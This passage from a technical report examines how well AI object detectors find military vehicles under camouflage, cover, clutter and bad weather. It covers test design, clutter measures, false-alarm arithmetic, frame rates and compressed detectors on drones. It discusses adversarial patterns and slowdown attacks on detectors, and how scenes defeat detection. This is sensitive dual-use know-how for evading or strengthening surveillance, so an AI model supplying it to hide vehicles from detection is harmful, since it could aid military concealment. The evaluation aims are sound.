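- Record distance as the length of the vehicle in pixels, so that the results apply to other lenses. Continue outwards until the detector begins to miss the plain vehicle, since a pattern has the most to gain there.
- Repeat every version in sun, under cloud and at dusk. A result for the patterned vehicle in poor light means little without one for the bare vehicle in the same light.
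- Run the detector that the system will really use, at its real threshold, along with several that the pattern's designer never had. If the opponent might capture the system, include a pattern computed against that detector.
- Before blaming or praising the pattern, check the print. Photograph it up close, and paste the digital version into pictures of the test site at its true size.
- Publish the number of pictures and misses for each version, and count a burst of similar frames as one look. Use more than one vehicle if the budget allows it.

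Twelve directions, four heights, three distances and three kinds of light give 432 pictures of each version, or 1,728 for all four. If the pictures were independent, that would usually be enough to detect a rise in misses from about 4% to 9%, but not a rise as small as YOLO11's.

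## Testing detection in clutter, under cover and in bad weather

A detector can miss a truck that nobody has painted or wrapped. Trees, haze, darkness or a parking place beside a barn can lower the detector's score for the truck below the threshold, and they cost an opponent little or nothing. In one Dutch test, branches, nets and other coverings lowered a detector's average precision on military vehicles from 87% to 57%, although most of the vehicles were close and in plain view. Tests also need scenes without vehicles, because almost all the scenes in a search of a large area are empty, and false alarms there can easily outnumber real finds.

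### How a scene hides a vehicle

The simplest cause of missed detections is distance, which leaves too few pixels on the object. *Robust Onion* (Pathak et al., 2026) tested detectors that accept typed descriptions on pixelated versions of the everyday photographs in the COCO collection. For the largest version of one detector, YOLO-World, mean average precision (mAP, the average of AP over all classes) fell from 47.5% to 12.6%. For the smallest, it fell from 37.5% to 5.3%, so the larger model kept a bigger share of its accuracy. Motion blur reduced accuracy much less than pixelation or air turbulence did.

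Partial cover hides the parts a detector relies on and complicates scoring. Suppose a tree hides the rear 55% of a truck and the detector's box fits the visible part exactly. If the tester's true box covers the whole truck, the IoU is 0.45, so the result counts as both a miss and a false alarm. If the true box covers only the visible part, the same detection is nearly perfect. A test plan should therefore state which rule it uses. When vehicles in a tightly parked column hide each other, the boxes around two real trucks can also overlap so much that non-maximum suppression deletes one as a duplicate.

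Haze lowers contrast. It adds the same pale veil to a truck and to the field behind it, which shrinks the difference between them. Meteorologists traditionally define visibility V as the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, and in even haze the share that remains at distance d is

0.02^(d/V)

When visibility is 2 kilometres, a truck 1 kilometre away keeps only 14% of its contrast. If in clear air it was 40 brightness levels darker than the field, it is now about 6 levels darker. Software can stretch those 6 levels back to 40, but it amplifies the camera's noise by the same factor. Smoke also reduces contrast, but it is patchy and moves, so it may hide a vehicle completely in some frames and hardly at all in others.

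Lookalikes such as boulders, hay bales, sheds and wrecks mainly cause false alarms. They can also lead to misses, because if developers raise the detection threshold to exclude hay bales, the detector may miss a netted truck with a similar outline.

Context can mislead a detector too. Nearly every truck in the training photographs was on a road, so the detector may miss one in a stream bed or half inside a barn. Snow changes the context by hiding roads and covering roofs and bonnets, though a dark truck may stand out more against it than against grass.

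### Measuring how difficult a scene is

Testers want a number for a scene's difficulty so that they can compare trials. The oldest approach is to measure how much detail is visible on the target. In 1958 John Johnson, at a US Army laboratory, showed people scale models of military objects through image intensifiers and found the finest striped pattern they could resolve under the same conditions. His results, now called the Johnson criteria, give the number of pairs of dark and light stripes that must fit across the object's shorter side for people to succeed half the time. In a digital image, each pair needs at least two pixels.

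| Task | Stripe pairs | Pixels, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: something is there | 1 | 2 |
| Recognition: it is a tank, not a truck | 4 | 8 |
| Identification: it is a particular type of tank | 6.4 | 13 |

Engineers later fitted a curve for other levels of detail. If r is the number of stripe pairs on the object divided by the number in the table, the probability of success is

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

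Doubling the detail raises the probability from 50% to about 95%, and halving it lowers the probability to about 11%. By this standard, a truck has too little detail for recognition if it is only 7 pixels long after the detector shrinks the picture.

The Johnson criteria describe human vision and leave out colour, cover and most of the background, but the background matters a great deal. In a test by TNO, the same man in the same grey suit had to be about 60 pixels tall among dunes for a network to detect him with an average confidence of 80%, but only about 40 pixels tall in a city street.

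The signal-to-clutter ratio brings in the background. In a common version, the tester divides the picture into N blocks about twice the size of the target, measures the standard deviation σ of the brightness in each block, and computes

SCR = |average target brightness − average background brightness| / √((σ₁² + … + σ_N²)/N)

A truck 20 levels darker than its surroundings has a ratio of 4 in a smooth field where σ is 5, and 0.5 in a sunlit wood where σ is 40. The ratio leaves out shape and pattern, so a boldly striped truck has a ratio of zero if its average brightness equals the background's, even though anyone can see it. A single truck-sized shed may be the most confusing thing in the scene, but it barely changes σ.

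Feature congestion, a measure by Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, scores clutter without needing a target. A program calculates how much colour, contrast and edge direction vary around each point in a picture, then averages the results. The idea is that a new object has to be more unusual to stand out where these features already vary a lot. But the score for a forest is nearly the same whether the truck in it is red or green. The measure also doesn't account for what objects are, so it can't show that a row of civilian vans is a harder background for a military van than a flower bed.

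*SeamCam* (2026), a recent attempt at a better measure, scores how well an animal blends into a photograph. In a test where people judged which of two hidden animals was harder to detect, SeamCam's scores matched the majority's choice on 78.8% of the pairs. An older measure, CamOT, matched it on 54.1%, where chance would give 50%. This is real progress, but only in predicting how hard it is for people to detect animals. All of these measures are useful for describing a test scene, but none can replace running the detector on it.

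### A network compared with six people

TNO has also used a detector to measure how well camouflage patterns work. *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025) describes three experiments with YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast and by then rather old detector. The researchers wanted to know whether its confidence scores matched how easily people found the same soldier. If they did, armies could use the detector in place of some slow and expensive trials that rely on human observers.

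For the main comparison, the researchers pasted a man into photographs of dunes and of Amsterdam at many positions and sizes. His suit was either a single average colour or an irregular fractal pattern, with colours taken from one scene or the other. Six people then viewed 64 of the pictures four times each. They pressed a key when they found the man, then looked far away from him and moved their gaze closer until they could recognise him out of the corner of the eye. The distance between their gaze and the man at that point is called conspicuity.

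The detector and the people mostly agreed. The rank correlation between the detector's confidence and conspicuity was 0.76, where 1 would mean that both put the pictures in the same order. The correlation between confidence and search time was −0.65, meaning that people tended to take longer to find the man in pictures where the detector was less confident. Both had more difficulty when the suit's colours came from the surrounding scene. The detector's mean confidence was 0.63 with matching colours and 0.77 with the others.

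The detector and human observers disagreed at close range. A high-contrast fractal suit in dune colours broke up the shape of the man's arms and legs, and the detector often missed him when he was near but did better when he was further away. People had no such trouble. The researchers suggest that the detector needs to see most of a body, while people can recognise a person from a small part of one. A tester who relied on the detector would therefore have overrated this suit as protection against soldiers. Relying on human observers can also mislead a tester, since a detector may still fail in a scene where people find every vehicle easily.

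In a real film of a man walking through a forest in Dutch woodland camouflage, the detector found him in the great majority of the 950 frames but had difficulty when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree. On 14 of the frames, its scores still correlated with conspicuity, at 0.58, but not reliably with search time. People found him easily, in 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, so there was little variation in search time to explain.

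The evidence is promising but limited. Two of the six observers were among the researchers, none had a military background, and a man was present in every picture. The study used two background scenes and one forest film, and did not cover fog, rain or poor light. The researchers also accepted any box with a score above 0.0001, far below the threshold of a system in the field, so their detection results are weak evidence of how often such a system would miss a target.

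### Branches, nets and vehicles that stay visible

Armies have covered vehicles with nets and branches for over a century, but most detectors still learn from pictures of uncovered ones. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), working mainly at TNO, measured how much this weakens detection. They trained the detector GroundingDINO on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncovered military vehicle. They then tested it on 303 web photographs showing seven of those kinds under branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, which also reduces heat and radar signatures.

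| Training pictures | Uncovered vehicles | All covered vehicles | Branches and similar | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered vehicles only | 86.6% | 56.8% | 54.1% | 60.4% |
| With black bars across some pictures | 87.5% | 62.6% | 58.6% | 68.5% |
| With computer-generated camouflage in some pictures | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% |

The figures are mAP averaged over strict and lenient IoU levels. Training with generated camouflage recovered 13 of the 30 lost points without harming results on uncovered vehicles. Training with black bars recovered about 6, which suggests that part of the benefit came simply from exposure to half-hidden vehicles.

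Stein and colleagues attribute the 30-point fall mainly to the difficulty of telling similar types of vehicle apart, such as one tracked vehicle with a turret from another. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles in them remained clearly visible. The fall may therefore matter less to a commander who only wants to know that something armoured is under the trees. But the test did not cover drones at long range, which would have far fewer pixels to work with. It also used a single detector and a small, uneven set of pictures.

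Better public data would help, but there is little of it. According to *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), no public collection of military video contains severe cover, so its developers made their own sequences in which soldiers disappear behind walls, vehicles, rocks or smoke and then reappear. That is a reasonable way to develop a tracker, although staged disappearances may be tidier than real ones. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) notes that KIIT-MiTA, an existing collection of military drone pictures, doesn't represent the range of real conditions. A supplier's high score on such a collection therefore shows little about how well a system detects vehicles at the edge of a wood.

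A field trial by the Czech military university shows one way to collect better evidence. In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues (2025) placed six objects on a training range, about 180 to 360 metres from the observers. The objects included a vehicle under a net, a mortar under grass and two fake mortars, one made of plastic tube and one of logs. Twenty-three participants who didn't know where the objects were searched with the naked eye and then with instruments such as binoculars, a thermal scope and a small drone, for three minutes each. The forms recorded false reports as well as misses, along with how sure the observer was.

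A tester could put a detector's camera beside such observers and compare the results directly, but the design would need two changes. Each object had its own kind of cover at its own distance, so a difference between net and grass could be due to one being at 230 metres and the other at 310. Rotating the covers between positions would fix this. Everyone also searched with the naked eye first and tended to use the thermal scope and the drone late, so those instruments may be credited with finding objects that the observers already half suspected. Giving each group one instrument would solve that problem.

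These results fit the account that Alexander Schwegmann, a camouflage researcher at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gave in Saab's *Why camouflage designers can’t ignore AI* (2026). He considers AI strongest where people have to screen large amounts of sensor data quickly, and says it is "strongest on what it has seen often". The weaknesses he lists include heavily concealed objects, partial cover, low contrast, the wrong context and viewing conditions unlike those in training.

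Schwegmann also warns that modern nets may help the detector. Manufacturers print them from a template, so the pattern repeats, and a detector could learn that pattern and use it to find a truck that the net hides from people. The article offers no measurements, and Saab, which sells camouflage, stands to gain if customers worry about their old nets. But the idea is easy to test by comparing nets of the same colours with and without a repeating pattern. Schwegmann describes computed patterns as "sometimes quite fragile in the real world" and expects them to supplement ordinary camouflage, which agrees with the outdoor trials.

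### Rain, snow, fog and darkness

The most detailed recent figures on weather come from road traffic. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime pictures and tested them in four other conditions. Averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, AP50 fell by 0 to 3% of each detector's clear-weather score in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night.

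Miss rates give a somewhat different picture. For YOLO11m, the detector with the best scores in clear weather, the published recall figures convert to these:

| Missed by YOLO11m | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 24% | 24% | 26% | 23% | 40% |
| Trucks | 41% | 51% | 50% | 57% | 77% |
| People | 45% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 64% |

In fog, the AP50 for trucks rose slightly, from 63% to 66%, but the share of trucks missed also rose, by 10 percentage points. AP alone would therefore have suggested that fog did no harm. Snow hardly affected the detection of cars but made trucks considerably harder to find. Mahin and colleagues attribute such differences to size, structure and contrast. Another possible explanation is the training data, which contained almost 140,000 cars but only about 7,400 trucks, so the detector had seen far fewer kinds of truck.

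The night figure for trucks is based on only 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 90%. The fog pictures contain just 23 buses. The results for cars are much more reliable because there are at least 2,000 cars in every condition.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the clear pictures and the bad-weather pictures come from different collections, with different roads and cameras. The clear test pictures had about 11 cars each and the others only 4 or 5, so crowding probably made the clear scenes harder. The true effect of the weather on car detection may therefore be larger than the table shows. A test of the same stretch of road in sun and in fog would avoid the problem, and a buyer can ask for one.

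Confidence scores may look trustworthy even when the detector misses most of the trucks. Mahin and colleagues measured how far each detector's confidence differed from the share of its boxes that were right. For YOLO11m, the average gap was about 2 percentage points in clear weather and slightly smaller at night. This measure covers only the boxes the detector draws, so missed trucks don't affect it. A system that warns its operator when confidence is low can't warn about those trucks.

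With simulated weather, a tester can compare the same picture with and without the damage, which removes the problem of unequal scenes. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) applied graded corruptions to COCO photographs and found that all four detectors it tested got steadily worse as the corruption increased. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs a similar test with a confidence threshold of 0.001. No operator would use a threshold that low, so the results don't show how many targets a detector would miss in the field.

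Tests with simulated snow can also give different results from tests in real snow. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance pictures, the transformer-based detector DETR looked resilient when the researchers added artificial snow to example pictures. In real snow, the DETR in the road study lost 24% of its AP50. This may be because artificial flakes don't change the road, the roofs or the light. The road study's DETR also had an AP50 of only 28% in clear weather, so neither result is a good guide to transformers in general.

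*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) tested drone detectors in simulated fog. Those trained only on fog-free pictures scored lowest, and their scores varied most with the fog's thickness. Adding foggy pictures to the training set improved detection most. Once detectors had trained on them, cleaning up the picture before detection helped less.

The best-known figures for military systems come from the press. In 2024, Bloomberg reported on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite pictures. It said that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and only about 30% in snow. Bloomberg did not give the number of pictures, the false alarms or the amount of snow in the training data. The figures are now dated,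 and newer public ones for Maven are hard to find. The 30% is not a sound estimate for a current system, but it is a good reason to ask a supplier for results from the season and region where the system will operate.

### Benchmarks with hidden objects, and with nothing hidden

A separate line of research, called camouflaged object detection, develops models to find things that blend into their surroundings. These models usually outline the object pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box around it. Most of the pictures used in this research show animals, such as spiders, insects and snakes.

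Researchers have mostly tested their models on pictures that contain a hidden object. A model that always outlines something can do very well on such tests, which makes the scores hard to use for a search. *CAMotion* (2026) lists what the standard collections hold. NC4K, which is used only for testing, has 4,121 annotated pictures. COD10K includes 4,934 pictures without a camouflaged object, but researchers usually leave these out because they have no annotations, according to Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*.

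Chen and colleagues built a collection of 16,245 pictures to show the consequences. The test set has 5,210 pictures with a camouflaged object, 1,000 empty scenes and 2,000 scenes with an object in plain view. They ran three existing models as published, then retrained those and two others on the new collection. They also added their own model, OPCNet, which estimates whether any object is present before it produces an outline.

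| Model | False reports in empty scenes, as published | The same, after retraining | Camouflaged pictures classified correctly after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamoDiffusion | 95.3% | 8.4% | 90.9% |
| RUN | 94.8% | 7.6% | 89.2% |
| USCNet | 20.2% | 17.9% | 90.5% |
| VSCode | not tested | 7.4% | 85.6% |
| OPCNet | not tested | 5.0% | 93.0% |

Two of the published models falsely detected a camouflaged object in about 95% of the empty scenes. Retraining them with empty scenes cut that rate to about 8%. OPCNet did best on both measures in the table.

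Chen and colleagues write that OPCNet also had the lowest false-positive rate for objects in plain view, but their own results show 9.3% for VSCode and 18.1% for OPCNet. These errors matter less in a military search, because the model has only labelled an ordinary object as camouflaged, and an operator looking for trucks would want the report either way. False positives in empty scenes are the greater concern, and even a 5% rate is very high for a search, as the arithmetic below shows.

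### Asking a general model to find the object

Vision-language models accept pictures along with text, so a user can ask whether there is a vehicle under the trees. They have learned from far more varied pictures than any military detector, which might help them find vehicles under unusual cover. None of the recent tests described here measured how well they find hidden military vehicles, so the evidence is indirect.

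The closest test is probably Zhang, He and colleagues' *ChromouVQA* (2025), which hides shapes in patterns of coloured dots like those in colour-blindness tests. The models struggled to separate a figure from a cluttered background. Training them to match plain silhouettes with the hidden versions helped them recover the overall shape better. Coloured dots are rather artificial clutter, however, and a truck in a wood offers other clues, such as wheel tracks.

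Models are improving rapidly on broader tests. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual illusions and anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.0% and its successor Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.2%, while people scored 93.3%. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) collects tasks that multimodal models tend to fail. On three of the benchmark's measures, GPT-5 scored 42%, 71% and 65%, and GPT-5.5 scored 56%, 85% and 84%. Because models are improving this quickly, a failure from a year ago is weak evidence about a current model, so a buyer should test the model on the actual task.

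Combining outlining models with vision-language models also seems to help. *Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation with Cascaded Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that general outlining models often miss the subtle edges of camouflaged objects. Its method gives a vision-language model a soft outline along with the whole picture, so the context is kept. This gave better results on the standard benchmarks.

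Asking "where is the hidden truck?" implies that there is one, so a model may well point to a spot even when there is no truck. The test therefore needs some pictures with no hidden objects, a neutral question, and "nothing there" as an acceptable answer. *CFCamo* (2026) presents a system that can either detect a camouflaged object or abstain.

### Why false alarms decide a large search

Suppose a drone photographs 100 square kilometres and the software cuts the pictures into 10,000 tiles, each 100 metres square. Five of the tiles contain one vehicle each. The detector has a recall of 90%, so on average it finds 4.5 of the five. If it also reports a vehicle in 0.1% of the empty tiles, the operator gets about 10 false reports, and roughly one report in three is real. If that false-alarm rate is 1%, there are about 100 false reports and only one report in 23 is real.

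Even the worse detector is right about 99% of the empty tiles, but at OPCNet's 5%, the operator would still have about 500 false reports to check. At ten seconds each, that would take well over an hour, and the trucks may have left by then.

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the confidence threshold, but the detector then misses more vehicles. How many more depends on how far apart the scores of vehicles and backgrounds are. For illustration, if the highest score in each tile follows a bell curve, with the same spread for tiles with vehicles as for empty ones, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has mean scores for the two groups that are 3.6 standard deviations apart. The last column shows the results if haze lowers the vehicles' scores by one standard deviation and doesn't change those of the empty tiles.

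| False-alarm rate per empty tile | False reports | Vehicles found of 5, clear air | Vehicles found of 5, haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

In clear air, cutting the false reports from 100 to 10 makes the detector miss one more vehicle. In haze, it finds fewer vehicles to begin with, and the same cut makes it miss half of those. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so the exact numbers will differ, but the pattern will be the same. Reducing false reports without missing more vehicles is only possible if the scores for vehicles are further apart from the scores for everything else, which takes a better detector, a closer look or extra information.

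Checking a claimed false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes more empty scenes than most tests contain. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent empty tiles, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 empty tiles with no false alarms, and the 1,000 empty scenes in Chen and colleagues' test set could support a claim of 0.3% at best. Neighbouring tiles from one forest, like successive video frames, are not independent, so the empty tiles should come from many places in the region where the system will fly and include the sheds, hay bales and wrecks found there.

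## What faster processing fixes and what it does not

A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 10,000 tiles in the search just described would need almost 28 hours. Software can finish far sooner, which is why the camouflage researcher Alexander Schwegmann sees speed as AI's main benefit. Faster processing prevents misses caused by outdated pictures or long gaps between them, and it gives a detector more chances to find an object it missed for a moment. It helps very little when the detector misses a truck in every frame. If the speed comes from using a smaller or cruder model, the detector may miss more objects.

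### The case for speed

By the time a slow system reports a truck's position, the truck has moved. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale*, filmed traffic from a drone with a 122-megapixel camera that takes a picture every two seconds. Loading one picture, cutting it into tiles, running a detector on every tile and merging the results took about 5 seconds with a small YOLO model and about 17 seconds with Cascade R-CNN, an older design. A truck at 54 kilometres an hour travels roughly 75 to 250 metres in that time. Zhu and colleagues therefore judge a tracking system at each moment by the newest result it has finished. Under this rule, the system that performs best when delay is ignored can rank lower.

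Trackers also need frames that are close together in time, because many of them link boxes that overlap from one frame to the next. If an 8-metre truck moves at that same speed, its boxes in two frames a tenth of a second apart have an IoU of about 0.68, but in frames a second apart they don't overlap at all. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a crossing where eight cameras share one Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that is also common on drones. The computer processed each camera's images so rarely that the developers had to give up tracking. A faster processor would have solved this.

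More frames also help when a detector misses an object only briefly, because a frame captured a moment later is enough to correct the miss. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines objects that a detector finds in one frame, misses in the next and finds again in the one after.

A faster system can search more ground in the same time, or the same ground in finer detail. With about eight times the computing speed, the same network could process pictures 1,280 pixels across instead of 448 without lowering the frame rate.

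### The same answer, sooner

Suppose a detector gives a striped truck a score of 0.2 and discards anything below 0.25. On a chip ten times as fast, the same model computes the same score from the same picture and wrongly discards the truck ten times sooner. To reduce the error, the developers have to use the extra speed to change the input or the model, for example with a sharper picture, a larger network or a different view.

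A faster detector can't remove all of the delay. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, about 3.4 seconds of the delay remained whether they ran Cascade R-CNN or a small YOLO model, presumably because loading and tiling took that long. In the *FlyPose* (2026) flight tests, frames from the drone's camera reached the onboard computer about 300 milliseconds after the event.

Choosing a detector for its speed can also reduce accuracy. The smallest YOLO26 model that Zhu and colleagues tested took 5.0 seconds per picture in total and had an AP50 of zero for trucks. Cascade R-CNN took 16.9 seconds and reached 87%. A large YOLO11 model reached 73% in 5.9 seconds, so a slow detector isn't always necessary. Trucks made up less than 3% of the labelled objects, so their scores are less certain than those for cars.

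### The arithmetic of repeated looks

The usual argument for a high frame rate assumes that each frame gives the detector an independent chance to find its target. If so, a detector that misses a truck in 30% of frames has a probability of 0.3^n of missing it in all n frames, or about 6 in a million for ten frames.

Now suppose that in 20% of encounters (single passes of a drone by a truck) the truck's pattern defeats the detector in every frame, while in the rest the detector misses 30% of frames at random. The probability of missing the truck throughout an encounter is then

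0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3^n

| Frames | All misses independent | Pattern defeats every frame in 20% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 9% | 27% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

After the third frame there is almost nothing left to gain, and no frame rate can bring the miss rate below 20%.

A test on single pictures may not reveal whether a detector's misses are independent or concentrated in certain encounters. If a detector misses every frame in 20% of encounters and 12.5% of frames in the rest, its overall miss rate on single frames is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%. A second detector with independent misses can have the same rate, yet after ten frames the first has missed 20% of the trucks and the second practically none. A tester can tell them apart by taking two frames from each encounter. The first detector fails on both frames in 21% of encounters,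 and the second does so in 9%.

Many misses last longer than a random, momentary lapse but still end, for example when the truck leaves a shadow or turns a corner. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents this with a two-state Markov chain, in which the detector switches at random between periods of seeing an object and periods of missing it. Its simulations used periods averaging up to 10 seconds.

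To see what this does to repeated looks, suppose that a detector misses a truck 30% of the time, in spells that last 2 seconds on average. If it misses the truck in one frame, the probability that it also misses it in a frame t seconds later is

0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−t/1.4)

Multiplying these probabilities along a series of frames gives the following results.

| Looks | Period covered | Detector misses the truck in every look |
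|---|---|---|
| 1 | an instant | 30% |
| 10, at 100 per second | 0.1 s | 29% |
| 10, at 10 per second | 1 s | 19% |
| 100, at 100 per second | 1 s | 18% |
| 10, at 1 per second | 10 s | 0.6% |

In this example, processing ten times as many frames in the same second reduces the miss rate by only one percentage point, while spreading ten frames over ten seconds reduces it to less than 1%. The detector benefits far more from waiting than from a higher frame rate, although waiting wouldn't help against a camouflage pattern that fools it for the whole encounter.

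### How long misses last in real video

Researchers who build trackers have known for years that misses persist from one frame to the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that most probabilistic trackers nevertheless treat misses as independent. In their example from a driving dataset, a detector loses a distant car for three frames and then finds it again. Before the gap, the tracker was 99.9% sure that the car existed. If the detector normally misses 5% of the time and the misses are independent, the tracker should put the chance that the car still exists after three misses at only 11%, because three in a row are so unlikely. If misses tend to persist, the figure is 87.5%.

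Motro and Ghosh gave their tracker a hidden "detectable" state for each car, so that it could keep tracking a car that the detector had temporarily lost. This raised an overall tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weak one. The small gain is unsurprising, since better tracking can't supply detections that the detector never made.

Allowing for persistent false alarms helped much more, raising the scores from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7. In one sequence, the detector mistook the combination of a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a car, with a score of about 0.15 in frame after frame. In a worked example based on that sequence, a tracker that treats four such boxes as independent evidence assigns a 99.8% probability to a car that isn't there, and it would reach that figure sooner at a higher frame rate. *High-temporal-resolution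 event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes a similar risk in a method that fills gaps by carrying earlier detections forward, because it can carry false ones forward too.

*GateTrace* (2026) counts long misses more directly. It traces why a system for counting people in crowds missed 65 or 66 crossings by people who were hard to see. In 20 of these cases, no box could be linked to the person within a second before or after the crossing. A missing box, an inaccurate one or confusion with a neighbour could explain that. In another 23 cases, the system had boxes for the person, but their tracks showed no crossing. A higher frame rate might have caught some of the missed crossings, but probably few of the 20 with no usable box for two seconds.

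A tracker can bridge only short gaps in detection. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave several trackers the same pedestrian detections from a robot's laser scanner. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right position and identity in 45% of cases, the next best in 37%, and the rest in less than 1%. A version given the true identities and movements was right in 87% of cases, so better prediction could prevent many of these failures.

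Some methods fill in missing frames only when the detector has found the object both before and after the gap. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) describes one such method.

These studies concern cars and pedestrians near the camera, and comparable measurements for military drones are hard to find. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a way to argue that a self-driving car's perception is safe, notes that the relation between single-frame misses and whole encounters may also differ between conditions. A supplier therefore can't use a rule that worked in sunshine to calculate from single frames how often the detector will miss whole encounters in fog. It has to record encounters in fog and count how many the detector missed from start to finish.

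### Why a new angle helps more than a new frame

A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and processes 100 frames a second moves 0.3 metres between frames. If it passes a truck at a distance of 300 metres, ten frames cover about half a degree of viewing angle, so they show practically the same view. To change its viewing angle by 30 degrees, the drone has to fly about 160 metres, which takes over five seconds however fast its processor is. If it flies straight at the truck, the truck looks larger but the angle barely changes.

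Some researchers have made the choice of viewpoint part of the defence. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues trained two linked models. One combines each new picture with information from earlier ones and gives an answer. The other chooses the camera's next move, and training rewards it for moves that make the answer more accurate and less uncertain over several steps. Yang and colleagues report that this cut the success rate of adversarial patches by 95% across tasks including face recognition and object detection for driving. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), which describes their earlier version that chose each move only for its immediate benefit, also claimed a 95% reduction.

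The principle should carry over to drones, though the figure may differ. A patch covers one part of a scene, so a camera can often move to where the patch is distorted or out of view. A pattern that covers a whole truck leaves fewer such places. The drone pictures of the wrapped Peugeot suggest that a new angle can also be worse, so a drone should favour the angles at which patterns tend to fail.

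Running a second detector on the same frame is another way to use spare processing time. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) states that redundancy helps only if the components' errors are independent or weakly correlated. Two detectors trained on the same photographs may well miss the same truck.

### What a detector loses on an onboard chip

Drones have little power to spare, so engineers often shrink a detector before they install it. They can choose a smaller network or quantise the existing one, which means storing its numbers with 16 or 8 bits instead of 32. Rounding the numbers changes every score slightly, so a truck whose score was just above the detection threshold may drop below it.

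Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, measured both effects on YOLO12, which comes in five sizes. They added blur, noise and other damage to everyday photographs from the COCO collection. The last column shows the accuracy that remained under fairly strong noise, similar to the grain in a picture taken in poor light, calculated from their published losses.

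| YOLO12 version | Time per picture | mAP, clean pictures | mAP, noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 32-bit | 3.8 ms | 40.5% | 16.5% |
| Smallest, 16-bit | 2.2 ms | 40.4% | 16.5% |
| Smallest, 8-bit | 2.6 ms | 33.3% | 13.1% |
| Largest, 32-bit | 61.3 ms | 55.1% | 40.1% |
| Largest, 16-bit | 18.2 ms | 55.1% | 40.1% |
| Largest, 8-bit | 18.4 ms | 52.0% | 34.0% |

Rounding to 16 bits had almost no effect on accuracy. Rounding to 8 bits lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 7 points for the smallest model and 3 for the largest, and it generally made the models more sensitive to noise, though not to blur. Network size mattered much more. The largest model at 16 bits still processes 55 pictures a second, and on noisy pictures it keeps more than twice the accuracy of the smallest. A buyer choosing between the small model at 450 frames a second and the large one at 55 should probably take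 the large one, since the extra frames would show nearly the same view.

Karimov and colleagues conclude that 8-bit rounding gave the greatest speedup, but their timings show that the 16-bit version was slightly faster at all five sizes. On their desktop graphics card, 8-bit rounding reduced accuracy without being faster than the 16-bit version. Other chips may handle 8-bit numbers better. The researchers also tried adjusting the rounding with a mixture of clean and damaged pictures, which clearly helped only the largest model. They didn't test adversarial patterns, so their results don't support firm conclusions about painted trucks.

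Newer designs may lose less accuracy when compressed. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) states that YOLO26 keeps nearly all of its accuracy at 8 bits because it avoids operations that are difficult to round. A tester can easily check this by running the original and compressed detectors on the same pictures at the threshold the system will use.

The frame rate itself can also drop sharply. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks in which certain inputs overload the processing that follows the network and delay the results. The paper's defence, adversarial training focused on the background, restored a detector on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames a second. Ordinary crowded scenes can also slow a system. Several of the trackers that Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tested on a Jetson Orin fell below 10 updates a second in them. An average frame rate does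 not show these slowdowns, so a buyer should ask how long the slowest frames take in the busiest scenes.

### More computation for each decision

A fast system spends little computation on each picture. A model can instead compute for longer before it answers, which researchers call increasing inference-time compute. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps.

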